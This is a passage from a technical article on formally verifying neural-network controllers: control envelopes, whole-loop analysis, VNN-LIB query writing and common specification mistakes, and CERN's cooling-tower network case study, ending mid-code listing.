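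The derived conditions often contain squares and products of variables, in formulas with many "and" and "or" connectives. Standard network verifiers don't accept conditions of this form. Teuber and colleagues built a tool, N3V, that splits such a condition into many linear queries for an existing verifier and then checks any apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

### What the checks found

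Teuber and colleagues tried the method on cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance and airship steering, and it found unsafe networks in all three.

In the cruise-control problem, the car in front drives at a constant speed and the network sets the acceleration of the car behind. The invariant requires enough distance for an emergency stop. N3V took between 47 and 300 seconds per network. It found that a network with four layers of 64 neurons produced unsafe accelerations for about 3% of its inputs, some of which led to crashes in simulation. The team then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, N3V proved the network safe except when the cars were almost touching, where an emergency-braking back-up has to take over.

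For aircraft, the team reused an envelope that other researchers had proved for vertical collision avoidance. A separate network for each previous advisory advises the pilot to climb or descend. With the other aircraft in level flight, N3V proved two of the eight cases safe. In each of the other six, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs, taking 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one unsafe situation, the pilot has been told to climb, the network reverses this to a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The two safe results are limited because the analysis left out the advisory "clear of conflict", and because a partial search found counterexamples for both cases when the other aircraft could climb or descend.

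The airship had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. Its network flew 30,000 test steps without a crash, but N3V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The danger came from particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when a simulator draws each gust at random. Longer testing under the same wind model would probably have missed them too.

### A proof for a car on a highway

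Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to a car on a highway, where the other cars also change speed. Their proof is a good example of how many assumptions stand behind a short requirement like "the cars must not collide":

- There is a single straight lane, with one other car either ahead or behind.
- No car drives backwards or exceeds a known top speed, and acceleration and braking have known limits.
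- The controlled car can always brake with at least a certain strength, though perhaps less than its maximum.
- The controller runs at least every τ seconds, at regular or irregular intervals. The other car may change its acceleration at any time.
- At the start, a crash is still avoidable.

Suppose the controlled car is behind. A car at position x and speed v that brakes with strength b stops at x + v²/(2b). In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can, with strength B, while the controlled car can count only on its weakest guaranteed braking b. It may also continue at its chosen acceleration a for τ seconds before it gets to brake. If it is still moving by then, and isn't already braking harder than b, the choice of a is safe when

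x + v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)(vτ + aτ²/2) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B),

where x′ and v′ are the position and speed of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. The third term is the extra distance due to the reaction time.

A single assumption about the brakes can account for more than half of the required distance. Suppose two cars, each 5 m long, are travelling at 30 m/s, and the rear car holds its speed for a reaction time of one second before braking (again invented values). If the front car can brake at 6 m/s² and the rear car can be relied on for only 4 m/s², their positions must be more than 72.5 m apart. If the rear car can also be relied on for 6 m/s², 35 m is enough.

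KeYmaera X checked the proof of the envelope, but both trained networks failed the condition. The first had 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. The team trained the second network with far more emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with a braking front car, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from those again led to thousands of crashes.

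The envelope was still useful. In 1,000 runs with a braking front car, the first network crashed 996 times. When the team evaluated the controller monitor at every decision and replaced unsafe commands, the same network did not crash at all. A team whose network fails verification can use the monitor in this way, provided that a safe alternative command always exists.

The simulator was also unreliable. In 221 of the second network's crash cases, the simulated car crashed even when it performed an emergency brake, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator advanced the motion in coarse time steps. With finer steps, the emergency-braking crashes disappeared, but the car still crashed under the network's control in almost all of these cases.

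### Can a safety requirement be refined to the network?

In aeronautics, engineers refine the requirements on a system into a correct and comprehensive specification for each component, then check each component against its own specification. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, argue that engineers cannot do this for a neural network, because such a specification usually doesn't exist. Instead, a set of examples defines what the network should do, but only at individual points. They add that, even with a full specification, training would not guarantee that the network meets it.

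Their alternative is to verify that the whole loop never reaches an unsafe state, without writing a separate specification for the network. They tried this on ACAS Xu, which uses several small networks to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The controller ran once per second for up to 20 seconds. Both aircraft flew at fixed speeds and the same altitude, and the intruder kept to a straight course. After about 12 days of computing, the analysis had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe and left the other 9.7% undecided.

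The objection is correct about complete specifications. The condition on the fan falls far short of describing a good fan controller, since a controller that always runs the fan at full speed satisfies it. An envelope isn't enough for a certification process that requires a complete specification for every component.

But a proof of safety needs only a condition that is sufficient to exclude one hazard, not a complete specification. The cruise-control and aircraft studies show that engineers can derive such conditions even for nonlinear plants. The point about training is also well founded, as most of the networks described above failed their first check. Those failures are a reason to verify each trained network under either approach.

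The objection remains strong when the network takes an input such as a camera image. An envelope refers to physical quantities such as distance and speed, and nobody can write down which images correspond to a distance of 40 m. The objection also still applies when nobody can find an invariant. Verifying the whole loop requires no invariant, but it too depends on a plant model, and the ACAS Xu study's assumptions of straight courses and fixed speeds are at least as restrictive as those in the highway proof.

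### Choosing between the two routes

| | Control envelope | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A plant model, a proven envelope and an invariant | A plant model and a set of starting states |
| Duration of the guarantee | Unlimited | Usually a fixed number of steps |
| States checked | All states in the invariant | An over-estimate of the states this network can reach |
| After retraining | Repeat the network check only | Repeat the whole analysis |
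| Common way to fail | Nobody finds a suitable invariant | The computed region grows until the answer is "unknown" |

An envelope is the better choice when the plant has few state variables and well-understood physics, when it runs indefinitely, or when the team expects to retrain the network often. An envelope is especially attractive if the literature already contains a proven one. The whole-loop route suits short manoeuvres with a clear end, and plants that have simulation models but no known invariant.

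The envelope route can also reject a safe network. Suppose a fan network cools strongly enough that water starting at 25 °C never gets above 27 °C, but would command only 0.5 at 30 °C. It fails the condition at 30 °C, even though the water never gets that hot. A whole-loop analysis from 25 °C could prove the network safe. The control engineer can often avoid the rejection by choosing a smaller invariant, such as T ≤ 28, and deriving the condition again.

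Teuber and colleagues compared N3V with four whole-loop tools on the cruise-control problem, testing the other tools on only 0.009% of the states that N3V had verified. One of the four took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three reached no verdict. N3V took 124 seconds to prove safety for unlimited time. The comparison favours N3V, because its time doesn't include building and proving the envelope, and the other tools came from a 2022 competition.

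Whole-loop tools have improved since. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a new one, CLIPPER, which solved two of the largest problems from the 2025 ARCH competition that CORA could not solve in the same tests. One was an aeroplane model with 12 state variables, for which an invariant would be hard to find by hand. The tests replaced continuous motion with discrete time steps, so the results hold for the simplified models. The coarse steps in the highway simulator show why an engineer should check how the discrete model differs from continuous motion before relying on such a proof.

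The choice is less clear for CERN's cooling towers than in the fan illustration. The towers switch between three modes that each cool the water differently, so a single term like 0.8u cannot describe them all. An invariant would have to hold through every change of mode. *Case Study*, a thesis proposal from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), where VerSAILLE originated, leaves open whether the method applies directly to such a switched plant or needs changes first.

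## Writing a property that a verifier accepts

The control engineer hands over a condition on the fan command and a list of assumptions about the plant. The formal-methods expert must turn these into a file that a verifier can read. The expert first decides how much behaviour the property should cover: one evaluation of the network, two evaluations, a fixed number of control steps, or unlimited time. This choice determines which tools can check the property and what a positive result means.

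### One evaluation

In the formulas below, g(m) is the fan command that the controller gives when the sensor reads m. A property of one evaluation looks like this:

29.9 ≤ m ≤ 30.1 ⇒ g(m) ≥ 0.625.

In words, the command is at least 0.625 whenever the reading is between 29.9 °C and 30.1 °C. Network verifiers accept properties of this form directly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the properties that the competing tools had to process. The input and output conditions could each combine inequalities with "and" and "or", so one property could cover several separate regions.

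The water's temperature isn't part of this property, so the safety claim still relies on the control engineer's induction.

The expert also has to find out what a tool's "proved" verdict means. SobolBox, which entered the 2026 competition, evaluates the network at many inputs and then searches for extreme outputs. If none of the outputs it finds violates the property, it can report the same verdict as a tool that has proved the property. Its developer's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. They are useful test results, but a safety case can't cite them as proofs.

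### Two evaluations

Some requirements compare what the network does in two situations. "Warmer water never gets less cooling" is a monotonicity property:

m ≤ m′ ⇒ g(m) ≤ g(m′).

For the fan, a robustness property could read:

|m − m′| ≤ 0.2 ⇒ |g(m) − g(m′)| ≤ 0.3.

The 0.2 is there because two readings of the same water can differ by 0.2 °C if each can be wrong by 0.1 °C. The 0.3 is an invented limit on how far the fan may jump as a result.

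Both formulas apply to every pair of readings, so the verifier has to analyze two runs of the network at once. Many published robustness results avoid this by fixing one of the two inputs. If m′ is always 27 °C, then g(m′) is a known number, and the verifier has to analyze only one run. But the proof then covers only readings close to 27 °C. If an engineer repeated the proof at every whole degree with a radius of 0.2 °C, 60% of the temperature range would remain unchecked.

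Like robustness, monotonicity can't replace the safety requirement, since a controller that never turns the fan on is both robust and monotonic. A network that chooses between separate commands, such as "climb" and "descend", can't be robust at every input, because it has to switch between them somewhere. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) mentions a variant of robustness that allows such switches close to the boundary between two decisions.

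### Properties over time

For a fixed number of steps k, the property says that the plant stays in the safe set from every permitted start:

x_0 in the starting set ⇒ x_t in the safe set, for t = 0, 1, …, k.

With a sample every 15 seconds, k = 240 covers one hour. Whole-loop verifiers such as CORA accept properties of this kind, but a proof covers only that hour.

Experts often write requirements about time in a temporal logic before choosing a tool. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run as a sequence of steps. The hard limit on the water becomes

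G (T ≤ 30),

where G means "at every step from now on". Another operator, F, means "at some later step". LTL counts steps and has no clock, so "within 30 seconds" has to become a number of steps.

Signal temporal logic (STL) works with continuous signals and real time. The compressor trip from the hazard study could read

G_{≤86400} ((m ≥ 55 and on) → F_{≤30} off),

where the subscripts are time limits in seconds. In words, at any moment in the next 24 hours, if the reading is at least 55 °C while the compressor is running, the compressor is off at some moment within the following 30 seconds. This formula is weaker than the requirement. A compressor that stops for one second and then restarts by itself satisfies it, although the requirement lets only an operator reset the trip. The expert would have to add that the compressor stays off until a reset.

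STL can also measure how close a run comes to a violation. A run in which the water peaks at 29.6 °C satisfies T ≤ 30 with a margin of 0.4 °C. Testing tools can look for counterexamples by searching for runs with smaller and smaller margins. STL users call this margin "robustness", which is different from the robustness property above.

An "eventually" without a deadline is hard to use in practice because no finite run can refute it: the event could still happen later. In *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recommend adding a fixed deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property. They wrote formulas for a self-parking car and for a system that doses anaesthetics. For the car, "the car reaches its parking space" becomes "time C must never arrive before the car has reached its parking space".

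One of their formulas doesn't match the sentence above it. According to the sentence, if the car is moving, it has not sensed a red light within the last second. Under the formula, the car must not keep moving for more than one second after sensing a red light. A car that stops half a second after sensing the light satisfies the formula but violates the sentence while it is braking. The formula is probably the intended rule, since no car can stop instantly. But a reviewer who read only the English would approve a different rule from the one a tool would check.

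Few network verifiers accept temporal logic. Fink and colleagues point to general model checkers such as NuSMV, which accept rich properties and plant models, but warn that most general tools for systems mixing software and physics don't scale to large networks. In most projects, the expert therefore has to reduce the formula to a simpler property.

### Certificates for unlimited time

G (T ≤ 30) has no end, so no tool can check it by computing one step after another. The expert needs a certificate, which is a function of the plant's state that reduces the question to a single step. A barrier function B proves safety if it satisfies three conditions:

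- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 at the next step, whatever the permitted disturbances do.

The state can then never cross from the starting side to the unsafe side. In the fan example, B(T) = T − 30, and the third condition is the induction step the control engineer already proved.

A Lyapunov function V proves convergence. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it gets smaller at every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. This suits functional requirements such as "the temperature should stabilize around 30°C". The conditions usually hold only in some region around the target, so the guarantee covers only runs that start in a part of that region that no run can leave.

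For both certificates, the one-step condition involves the network and the plant. If the expert can write the plant as extra layers of the network, an ordinary network verifier can check the condition. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition took this approach. In cersyve, three tools settled all 12 instances: six certificates held and six failed. In the other, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 queries about the stability of a small quadrotor, while the other tools either proved nothing or didn't take part. These queries represented the quadrotor as a small neural network trained to imitate the real equations of motion, so the proofs apply to the imitation, and somebody has to bound its error separately.

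### The query describes a violation

Because a verifier searches for a counterexample, the expert has to describe the violation and not the requirement:

| | Requirement | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | for every m from 29.9 to 30.1 | is there an m from 29.9 to 30.1 |
| Output | g(m) ≥ 0.625 | with g(m) < 0.625? |

If no input violates the requirement, the tool returns "unsat", short for "unsatisfiable". If it returns "sat", it has found a counterexample. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard query format leaves the person writing the file to negate the requirement.

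Suppose the expert forgets to negate the requirement and enters g(m) ≥ 0.625. The verifier then looks for a reading at which the fan is fast enough, and nearly every network has one. The result "sat" shows only that the controller does the right thing at one temperature, but the expert could mistake it for proof that the requirement always holds.

Compound conditions are more dangerous, because negation turns "and" into "or". Suppose the command must be at least 0.625 and at most 1. A violation is a command below 0.625 *or* above 1. If the expert writes "and" here, the verifier searches for a number that is both below 0.625 and above 1. No such number exists, so the verifier returns "unsat" for every network, including one that never turns on the fan.

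Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, give a realistic example with a neural network that steers a car in a crosswind. The road is 6 units wide, the position sensor can be wrong by 0.25, and the wind can shift by at most 1 per time step. They proved by induction that the car stays on the road if the network f satisfies

|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

for the current reading x and the previous reading y, both between −3.25 and 3.25. A violation means that the expression inside the bars is either at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. Their tool turned these two cases into separate queries for the verifier Marabou, and the requirement holds only if both come back "unsat".

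The opposite of "at least" is "less than", but not every tool can read a strict inequality. Agate, an early-stage entrant in 2026, couldn't yet. The expert can write "at most" instead, so that a command of exactly 0.625 also counts as a violation. This makes the requirement slightly stricter, which is safe.

When a requirement is that something must be possible, such as the controller reaching full fan speed, the expert enters the condition without negating it. A result of "sat" then means the requirement is met.

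### Degrees and scaled inputs

Networks usually train better on numbers close to zero, so a program often scales each measurement before the network receives it. Suppose that the fan network expects

z = (reading − 25) / 5.

A reading of 25 °C becomes 0, and 30 °C becomes 1. Suppose also that the network's output y is the fan command, which a limiter clips to between 0 and 1.

The control engineer's condition, corrected for sensor error, required a command of at least (m − 29.4) / 0.8 for readings from 29.4 °C to 29.9 °C and at least 0.625 from there to 30.1 °C. Substituting m = 25 + 5z gives

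(25 + 5z − 29.4) / 0.8 = 6.25z − 5.5.

The boundaries 29.4, 29.9 and 30.1 become 0.88, 0.98 and 1.02. So the query asks for a value of z with either of these violations:

- z is between 0.88 and 0.98, and y is below 6.25z − 5.5.
- z is between 0.98 and 1.02, and y is below 0.625.

At z = 0.98, both limits are 0.625, so the two pieces meet without a gap. Colder readings need no check, because any command is acceptable there.

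Suppose the expert forgets the scaling and lets the network's input range from 29.4 to 30.1. The verifier cannot detect that these numbers were meant as degrees. An input of 29.4 corresponds to a reading of 25 + 5 × 29.4 = 172 °C, so the proof would cover water between 172 °C and 175.5 °C.

The mistake can hide a real fault. For example, a network that computes y = 0.5z commands 0.5 at 30 °C, which is too little, so the water can pass the limit. With the correct query, the verifier finds this fault immediately. In the mistaken query, y is at least 14.7, which the limiter clips to full speed, so the verifier reports that the property holds.

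A scaling error can also appear later, if a team retrains the network with a divisor of 6 instead of 5 and reuses the old file. The range from 0.88 to 1.02 then corresponds to readings from 30.28 °C to 31.12 °C, so the query misses every reading it was meant to check, even though its numbers still look reasonable.

The simplest protection is to make the scaling the first layer of the network file, since it is only a subtraction and a division. The query can then use degrees, and retraining updates the scaling together with the weights. The plant's computer has to run the same file, or it will scale twice.

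### When the tool accepts only boxes

In the sloping part of the condition, the smallest acceptable command depends on the reading, but many verifiers accept only a box of inputs (a fixed range for each) and fixed limits on the outputs. Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou in 2022 because the faster families of tools available then could not process an inequality that mixed inputs with outputs.

To use such a tool, the expert can cut the slope into steps. Each box needs a single limit, and the limit has to be high enough for the warmest reading in the box:

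| Reading | Command actually needed | Command the box demands |
|---|---|---|
| 29.4 to 29.5 °C | 0 to 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 29.5 to 29.6 °C | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 29.6 to 29.7 °C | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 29.7 to 29.8 °C | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 29.8 to 29.9 °C | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.625 |

At the cold end of each box, the property requires a command 0.125 higher than safety requires. A network that always commands 0.05 above the true limit is safe but would fail the property. The tool's limitation has changed the requirement, and if nobody records this, the control engineer may spend weeks retraining a safe network.

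Taking the limit from the cold end of each box would be a more serious mistake. Networks would pass more easily, but the command could be up to 0.125 too small, and the water could reach 30.1 °C.

Smaller boxes reduce the excess. With fifty boxes, each 0.01 °C wide, it falls to 0.0125. Splitting one input this way takes little computation, but splitting each of six inputs into ten slices would make a million boxes.

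There is also a way to avoid the steps altogether. The expert adds a connection that carries the input directly to the end of the network, followed by a layer that computes

w = y − 6.25z + 5.5.

The violation is then w < 0, which involves only an output. The LinearizeNN benchmark, which concerns a network that steers an aircraft on a taxiway, uses this trick because the limits on the network's output depend on its input. Ladner and colleagues report that nine of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition solved all 60 of the benchmark's instances. The disadvantage is that the verifier checks a modified file, so somebody has to confirm that the original part is identical to the network on the plant's computer.

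### What VNN-LIB 1.0 lacked

The common format for these queries is VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file contains the inequalities, and the network is in a separate ONNX file. In version 1.0, the expert could not name two networks, or two evaluations of the same network. Files were also hard to review because each input and output needed separate lines. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

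Version 1.0 had no official grammar either, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and the programs accepted slightly different versions of the language. It also didn't define mathematically what a query meant. If two tools disagreed, the expert couldn't always tell from the standard which was right.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the foundations of a new version, released in May 2026. A file now begins by declaring each network with its inputs and outputs, and after that come the conditions. The violations for the fan look like this, leaving out the index that the format needs if z and y are arrays:

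```
(assert (or
  (and (>= z 0.88) (<= z 0.98)
       (< y (- (* 6.25 z) 5.5)))
  (and (>= z 0.98) (<= z 1.02)
       (< y 0.625))))
```

The operator comes before the numbers, so `(< y 0.625)` means that y is less than 0.625.

Each declaration also has a numeric type. Networks usually run with rounded numbers, such as 32-bit floating point, while many verifiers calculate as if numbers were exact. Using the new type `real` explicitly allows the verifier to treat numbers as exact, so readers know that rounding could invalidate the result on the deployed computer. A query is the question of whether any inputs make all its conditions true at once. Roy and colleagues also defined what every query means and used Agda, a proof assistant, to check the definitions for consistency.

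The standard still allows several mistakes. ONNX has no formal definition of what a network file computes, so Roy and colleagues advise teams to record the ONNX version with every result. The query doesn't identify a particular network file, so the person running the tool has to choose one and can run the right query on last month's network. The tool matches inputs by order, not by name. If the query lists water temperature before air temperature and the network file lists them the other way round, the types still match and the expert gets no warning. Types don't include units, so the mistake with degrees also goes undetected.

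### Monotonicity with two copies

Under version 1.0, experts who wanted to compare two evaluations of a network had to merge two copies of it into one large file. Others checked a weaker property instead. For example, a Collins Aerospace benchmark for a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last checks monotonicity only around selected points.

In version 2.0, the expert declares the fan network with input z1 and output y1, then declares a copy with input z2 and output y2 and marks it `equal-to` the original. A violation of true monotonicity is a pair of inputs in which the warmer one gets the lower command:

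```
(assert (<= z1 z2))
(assert (> y1 y2))
```

Two more conditions keep both inputs within the operating domain. For water from 5 °C to 30 °C and a sensor error of 0.1 °C, each normalized input must lie between −4.02 and 1.02. If the network has other inputs, such as air temperature, the expert must also require them to be equal in both copies. Otherwise the verifier may report a violation that only reflects the difference between a hot day and a cold day. The `equal-to` mark also lets a verifier reuse results from one copy for the other, which can save a great deal of time.

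A proof of monotonicity can make other checks much easier. If warmer readings never lower the command, the lowest command in a box occurs at its cold end. Checking the five boxes then takes only five ordinary evaluations of the network, at 29.4, 29.5, 29.6, 29.7 and 29.8 °C. The evaluation at 29.8 °C also covers readings up to 30.1 °C, because the limit stays at 0.625.

Copies can also represent successive steps. With a perfect sensor, two steps of the fan loop need a copy for T_1 and another for T_2, linked by the plant model:

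T_2 ≤ T_1 + 0.5 − 0.8·g(T_1).

The requirement is violated if T_2 + 0.5 − 0.8·g(T_2) > 30. Each further step needs another copy of the network, so this method only suits short periods and simple plants.

### What tools accept now

In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track were available in both versions of VNN-LIB. Tools fell back on version 1.0 when they met something they couldn't read. Four benchmarks in the second track existed only in version 2.0, and they give a better idea of what the tools can do:

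| Benchmark available only in VNN-LIB 2.0 | Tools that solved at least one of its 50 instances |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity of collision-avoidance networks | 5 |
| Non-linear conditions for cruise control | 5 |
| Comparison of collision-avoidance networks with the same structure | 4 |
| Network with several kinds of input | 2 |

With thirteen tools in the competition, the expert still has to check whether a particular verifier supports the property before writing it.

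On the monotonicity benchmark, four tools found counterexamples in all 50 instances and CORA found them in 47. The organisers had not yet received a description of the benchmark, so the results are evidence that the tools can process such queries, but little evidence about whether the networks behave badly.

In the cruise-control results, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 instances, while two other tools reported counterexamples for 17. These add up to 51, so at least one instance received both verdicts. The organisers penalised nobody, probably because a counterexample that missed the exact condition by at most 0.0001 still earned points but didn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. An engineer can avoid such disputes by adding a small margin to the property, for instance by requiring a command of 0.626 instead of 0.625.

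### The embedding gap and Vehicle

Scaling is one case of a wider problem. Engineers state requirements in physical quantities, while a network verifier knows only lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the two the embedding gap. They divide a complete proof into three parts, which for the fan are:

1. The network satisfies the condition on z and y. The verifier proves this.
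2. It follows that the controller satisfies the condition on degrees and fan commands. This depends on the scaling being right.
3. It follows that the water never exceeds 30 °C. This is the control engineer's induction.

The second part usually exists only as a few lines in somebody's script, and often nobody proves it.

Some inputs can take only certain values within a range. Suppose a network for a cooling tower receives the operating mode as 0 for ventilation, 1 for showering and 2 for bypass. A box from 0 to 2 also contains 0.5, which isn't a mode, so the verifier might find a counterexample that can never occur. The expert can avoid this with one query per mode, but ten independent yes-or-no inputs would need 1,024 queries.

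Vehicle is a language designed to close this gap. The engineer writes the requirement in physical units and includes the scaling in the specification. Without its type declarations, the flat part of the fan condition would look roughly like this:

```
scale m   = (m - 25) / 5
command m = fan (scale m)
safe      = forall m . 29.9 <= m <= 30.1
              => command m >= 0.625
```

The Vehicle compiler computes the scaled ranges, negates the requirement and produces the queries. It can also export the result to Agda, where an engineer can prove the third part. In the crosswind example, this connected a network of more than 20,000 nodes to a machine-checked proof that the car stays on the road. A control engineer can spot a wrong temperature much more easily in the four lines above than in the generated file.

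Vehicle can't check whether the engineer has written the scaling correctly. If the specification divides by 5 and the program on the plant divides by 6, the proof doesn't apply to the controller in use. But the number is visible in the specification, so a reviewer can compare it with the plant's program.

The evidence for Vehicle is still thin. *Vehicle* (2024) describes its verified car controller as a toy scenario, chosen because it was small enough to fit in the paper, and notes that a real car would have far more complicated surroundings and other goals. Cordeiro and colleagues add that Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, a French platform with its own specification language. CAISAR can combine several verifiers, but Cordeiro and colleagues don't say that it handles the embedding gap. For a network with a few inputs, a team can get much of the benefit without either tool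 by building the scaling into the network file and writing the query in degrees.

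## Two translations carried out at CERN

Engineers at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, have published two attempts to turn informal expectations of a neural network into exact properties. One concerns the preliminary cooling-tower network mentioned earlier, and the other a network that helps operators align a device that protects the accelerator. Neither starts from a quantitative hazard study, so both mainly illustrate the later steps, in which a plain sentence becomes a formula.

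### Six questions about a cooling-tower network

The controller chooses among three modes. In ventilation mode, a fan draws air up through the falling water. In showering mode, the fan is off and the air rises by itself. In bypass mode, the water skips the tower. In *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN*, Fernández Adiego lists three inputs to the network: the temperatures of the supply water and the outlet water, and the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach in the outside air. The network has four hidden layers of eight neurons. It scores each mode and computes a fan speed, and the program selects the mode with the highest score.

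Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wrote six properties in words and then as assertions in the PLC program. An assertion is a statement that should be true whenever the program reaches it, and a model checker searches for inputs that make it false. The table shortens one long variable name to `speed` and three temperature conditions to `warm`.

| Property | Question in words | Printed assertion |
|---|---|---|
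| Reachable modes | Can the network select this mode? | `NOT max_mode=0`, and the same for the other modes |
| Reachable fan speeds | Can the fan speed fall in this range (0–20%, 20–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%)? | `NOT (speed>=0 AND speed<20)`, and the same for the other ranges |
| Fan-speed limit | In ventilation mode, can the speed leave the range from 60% to 100%? | `max_mode=0 AND (speed>1 OR speed<0.6)` |
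| Monotonicity | If the mode is ventilation and all temperatures rise, does the mode change? | `NOT (warm AND max_mode!=2)`, where `warm` means that the three inputs are above 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1 °C |
| Softmax overflow | Can the final score of a mode be negative? | `NOT (modes_nn[0]<0 OR modes_nn[1]<0 OR modes_nn[2]<0)` |
| Robustness | If the inputs change slightly, does the selected mode change? | `NOT (max_mode_prev_cycle!=max_mode)` |

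Softmax is the function that turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

### When a counterexample is good news

The engineers want the network to be able to select every mode. To check that mode 0 is reachable, they assert that the network never selects it. A counterexample is a set of temperatures at which the network does select mode 0, so finding one shows that the mode is reachable. If no counterexample exists, the network never uses that mode, and the design is probably faulty.

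For the fan-speed limit, a counterexample is a failure, a set of temperatures at which the network chooses ventilation and runs the fan too slowly or too fast. A reader therefore can't tell whether the network did well from a results table that lists only "counterexample found: yes". Fernández Adiego's slides address this by separating properties that help engineers understand the network from properties whose violation is a problem.

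Questions about whether something can happen are also easy to formalize incorrectly. In their 2025 review, Fink and colleagues correctly handle the fan-speed question by asking a verifier to prove that the speed always stays outside the range, so that a counterexample shows the range is reachable. A CERN poster by Sommart and Fernández Adiego (2023), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, instead gives a formula stating that there is an input such that, *if* it lies in the permitted range, the fan speed is between 0.0 and 0.2. Any input outside the permitted range makes that "if" statement true, so the formula holds for every network. The two conditions should be joined by "and" rather than "if".

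### Three tools and an exhaustive test

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used three tools to check the properties. PLCverif translated the PLC program into C and passed it to CBMC, a model checker for C programs. Z3 is a general-purpose solver from Microsoft Research, and nnenum is a verifier built for neural networks. The times are in seconds, and those in the first two rows are averages per mode or per range.

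| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample found | If the assertion is right, this is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable modes | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | yes | good news |
| Reachable fan speeds | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | yes | good news |
| Fan-speed limit | 2,469 | 1,049 | not possible | yes | a fault |
| Monotonicity | 144 | 727 | under 1 | yes | a fault |
| Softmax overflow | 11 | not possible | not possible | no | good news |
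| Robustness | 3,517 | 2,820 | not possible | yes | information about where the mode changes |

The table has one "yes" for all three modes and another for all four speed ranges. Each mode and each range needs its own reachability result, because a network that never selects one of the modes is faulty even if it selects the other two.

PLCverif needed about 12.7 hours in total for the three modes and four ranges. The team also wrote a Python program that tested every possible input and checked all the properties at once, which took 288 seconds. Each temperature had one decimal place, which gave 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations. PLCverif's inputs were meant to have one decimal place too, so the test covered the same readings as the model checker. For a network this small, an exhaustive test is as good as a proof for those readings, and it was about 150 times faster than PLCverif.

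Testing every combination of inputs only works when there are few inputs. A fourth temperature with 131 possible values would make the test take about ten and a half hours, and a fifth would make it take eight weeks. A sensor that reports hundredths of a degree would produce readings that neither the test nor PLCverif covered, whereas nnenum covers every value between the limits.

### What had to change for nnenum

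The nnenum verifier was fast but could not process softmax, so the team removed that layer. Removing it does not affect questions about the selected mode, because softmax never changes which score is highest, but it left nothing to check for the overflow property.

The nnenum tool also accepted only one output layer, so the team split the network into one part for the mode and another for the fan speed. The fan-speed limit involves both outputs, so nnenum could no longer check it. It could not check robustness either, because that property compares two evaluations of the network. An expert could now try to express both properties in VNN-LIB 2.0, provided the chosen tool supports such queries.

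The team had to copy the weights by hand from the PLC program into another format and convert the result to ONNX. A copying error would mean that nnenum checked a different network from the one on the PLC. To guard against this, the team entered counterexamples into Siemens's PLC simulator, which runs the original program, and confirmed that the outputs matched. Replaying a counterexample takes little effort and catches errors in copying, scaling and rounding. It cannot catch a copying error that makes a faulty network look safe, because there is no counterexample to replay.

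### An audit of the assertions

TU Wien's *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023) archives the PLC code, the C code that CBMC ran and the scripts for the other tools. The listing in the paper may differ from those files, because the printed command runs a file whose name refers to property 7, although the paper has only six properties. The mistakes below are therefore in the published listing and don't prove the reported results wrong. Anyone relying on the results should first compare the listing with the archived code.

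The assertion for the fan-speed limit lacks the NOT that all the others have. As printed, it claims that for every input the mode is 0 and the fan speed is outside its limits. Even a perfect network violates this when it runs the fan at 80%, so a counterexample would not be evidence of a fault. The team has better evidence from the simulator, where they replayed a counterexample and concluded that the network does have this problem. But they credit that counterexample to nnenum, which could not check the property according to their own results table.

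**The number of the ventilation mode.** Ventilation is mode 0 in the fan-speed assertion and mode 2 in the monotonicity assertion. CERN's other documents are inconsistent in the same way. In Fernández Adiego's slides, a query uses output 0 for ventilation. The query on the poster covers nearly the same temperatures as the monotonicity assertion, and its expected output is 2. If ventilation is really mode 2 and showering is mode 0, the fan-speed assertion would fail whenever the network correctly turned off the fan for showering, even with its NOT restored.

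The unit of the fan speed is unclear, because one assertion compares the variable with 20 and another compares it with 0.6. If the variable is a fraction, every speed from 0 to 1 falls in the range "0 to 20", and the three higher ranges look unreachable. If it is a percentage, a speed of 80% violates the fan-speed limit because 80 is greater than 1. The poster gives the lowest range as 0.0 to 0.2, which suggests a fraction.

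With a fraction, and with a named constant in place of the mode number, the three assertions become:

```
NOT (max_mode = VENTILATION)
NOT (speed >= 0.0 AND speed < 0.2)
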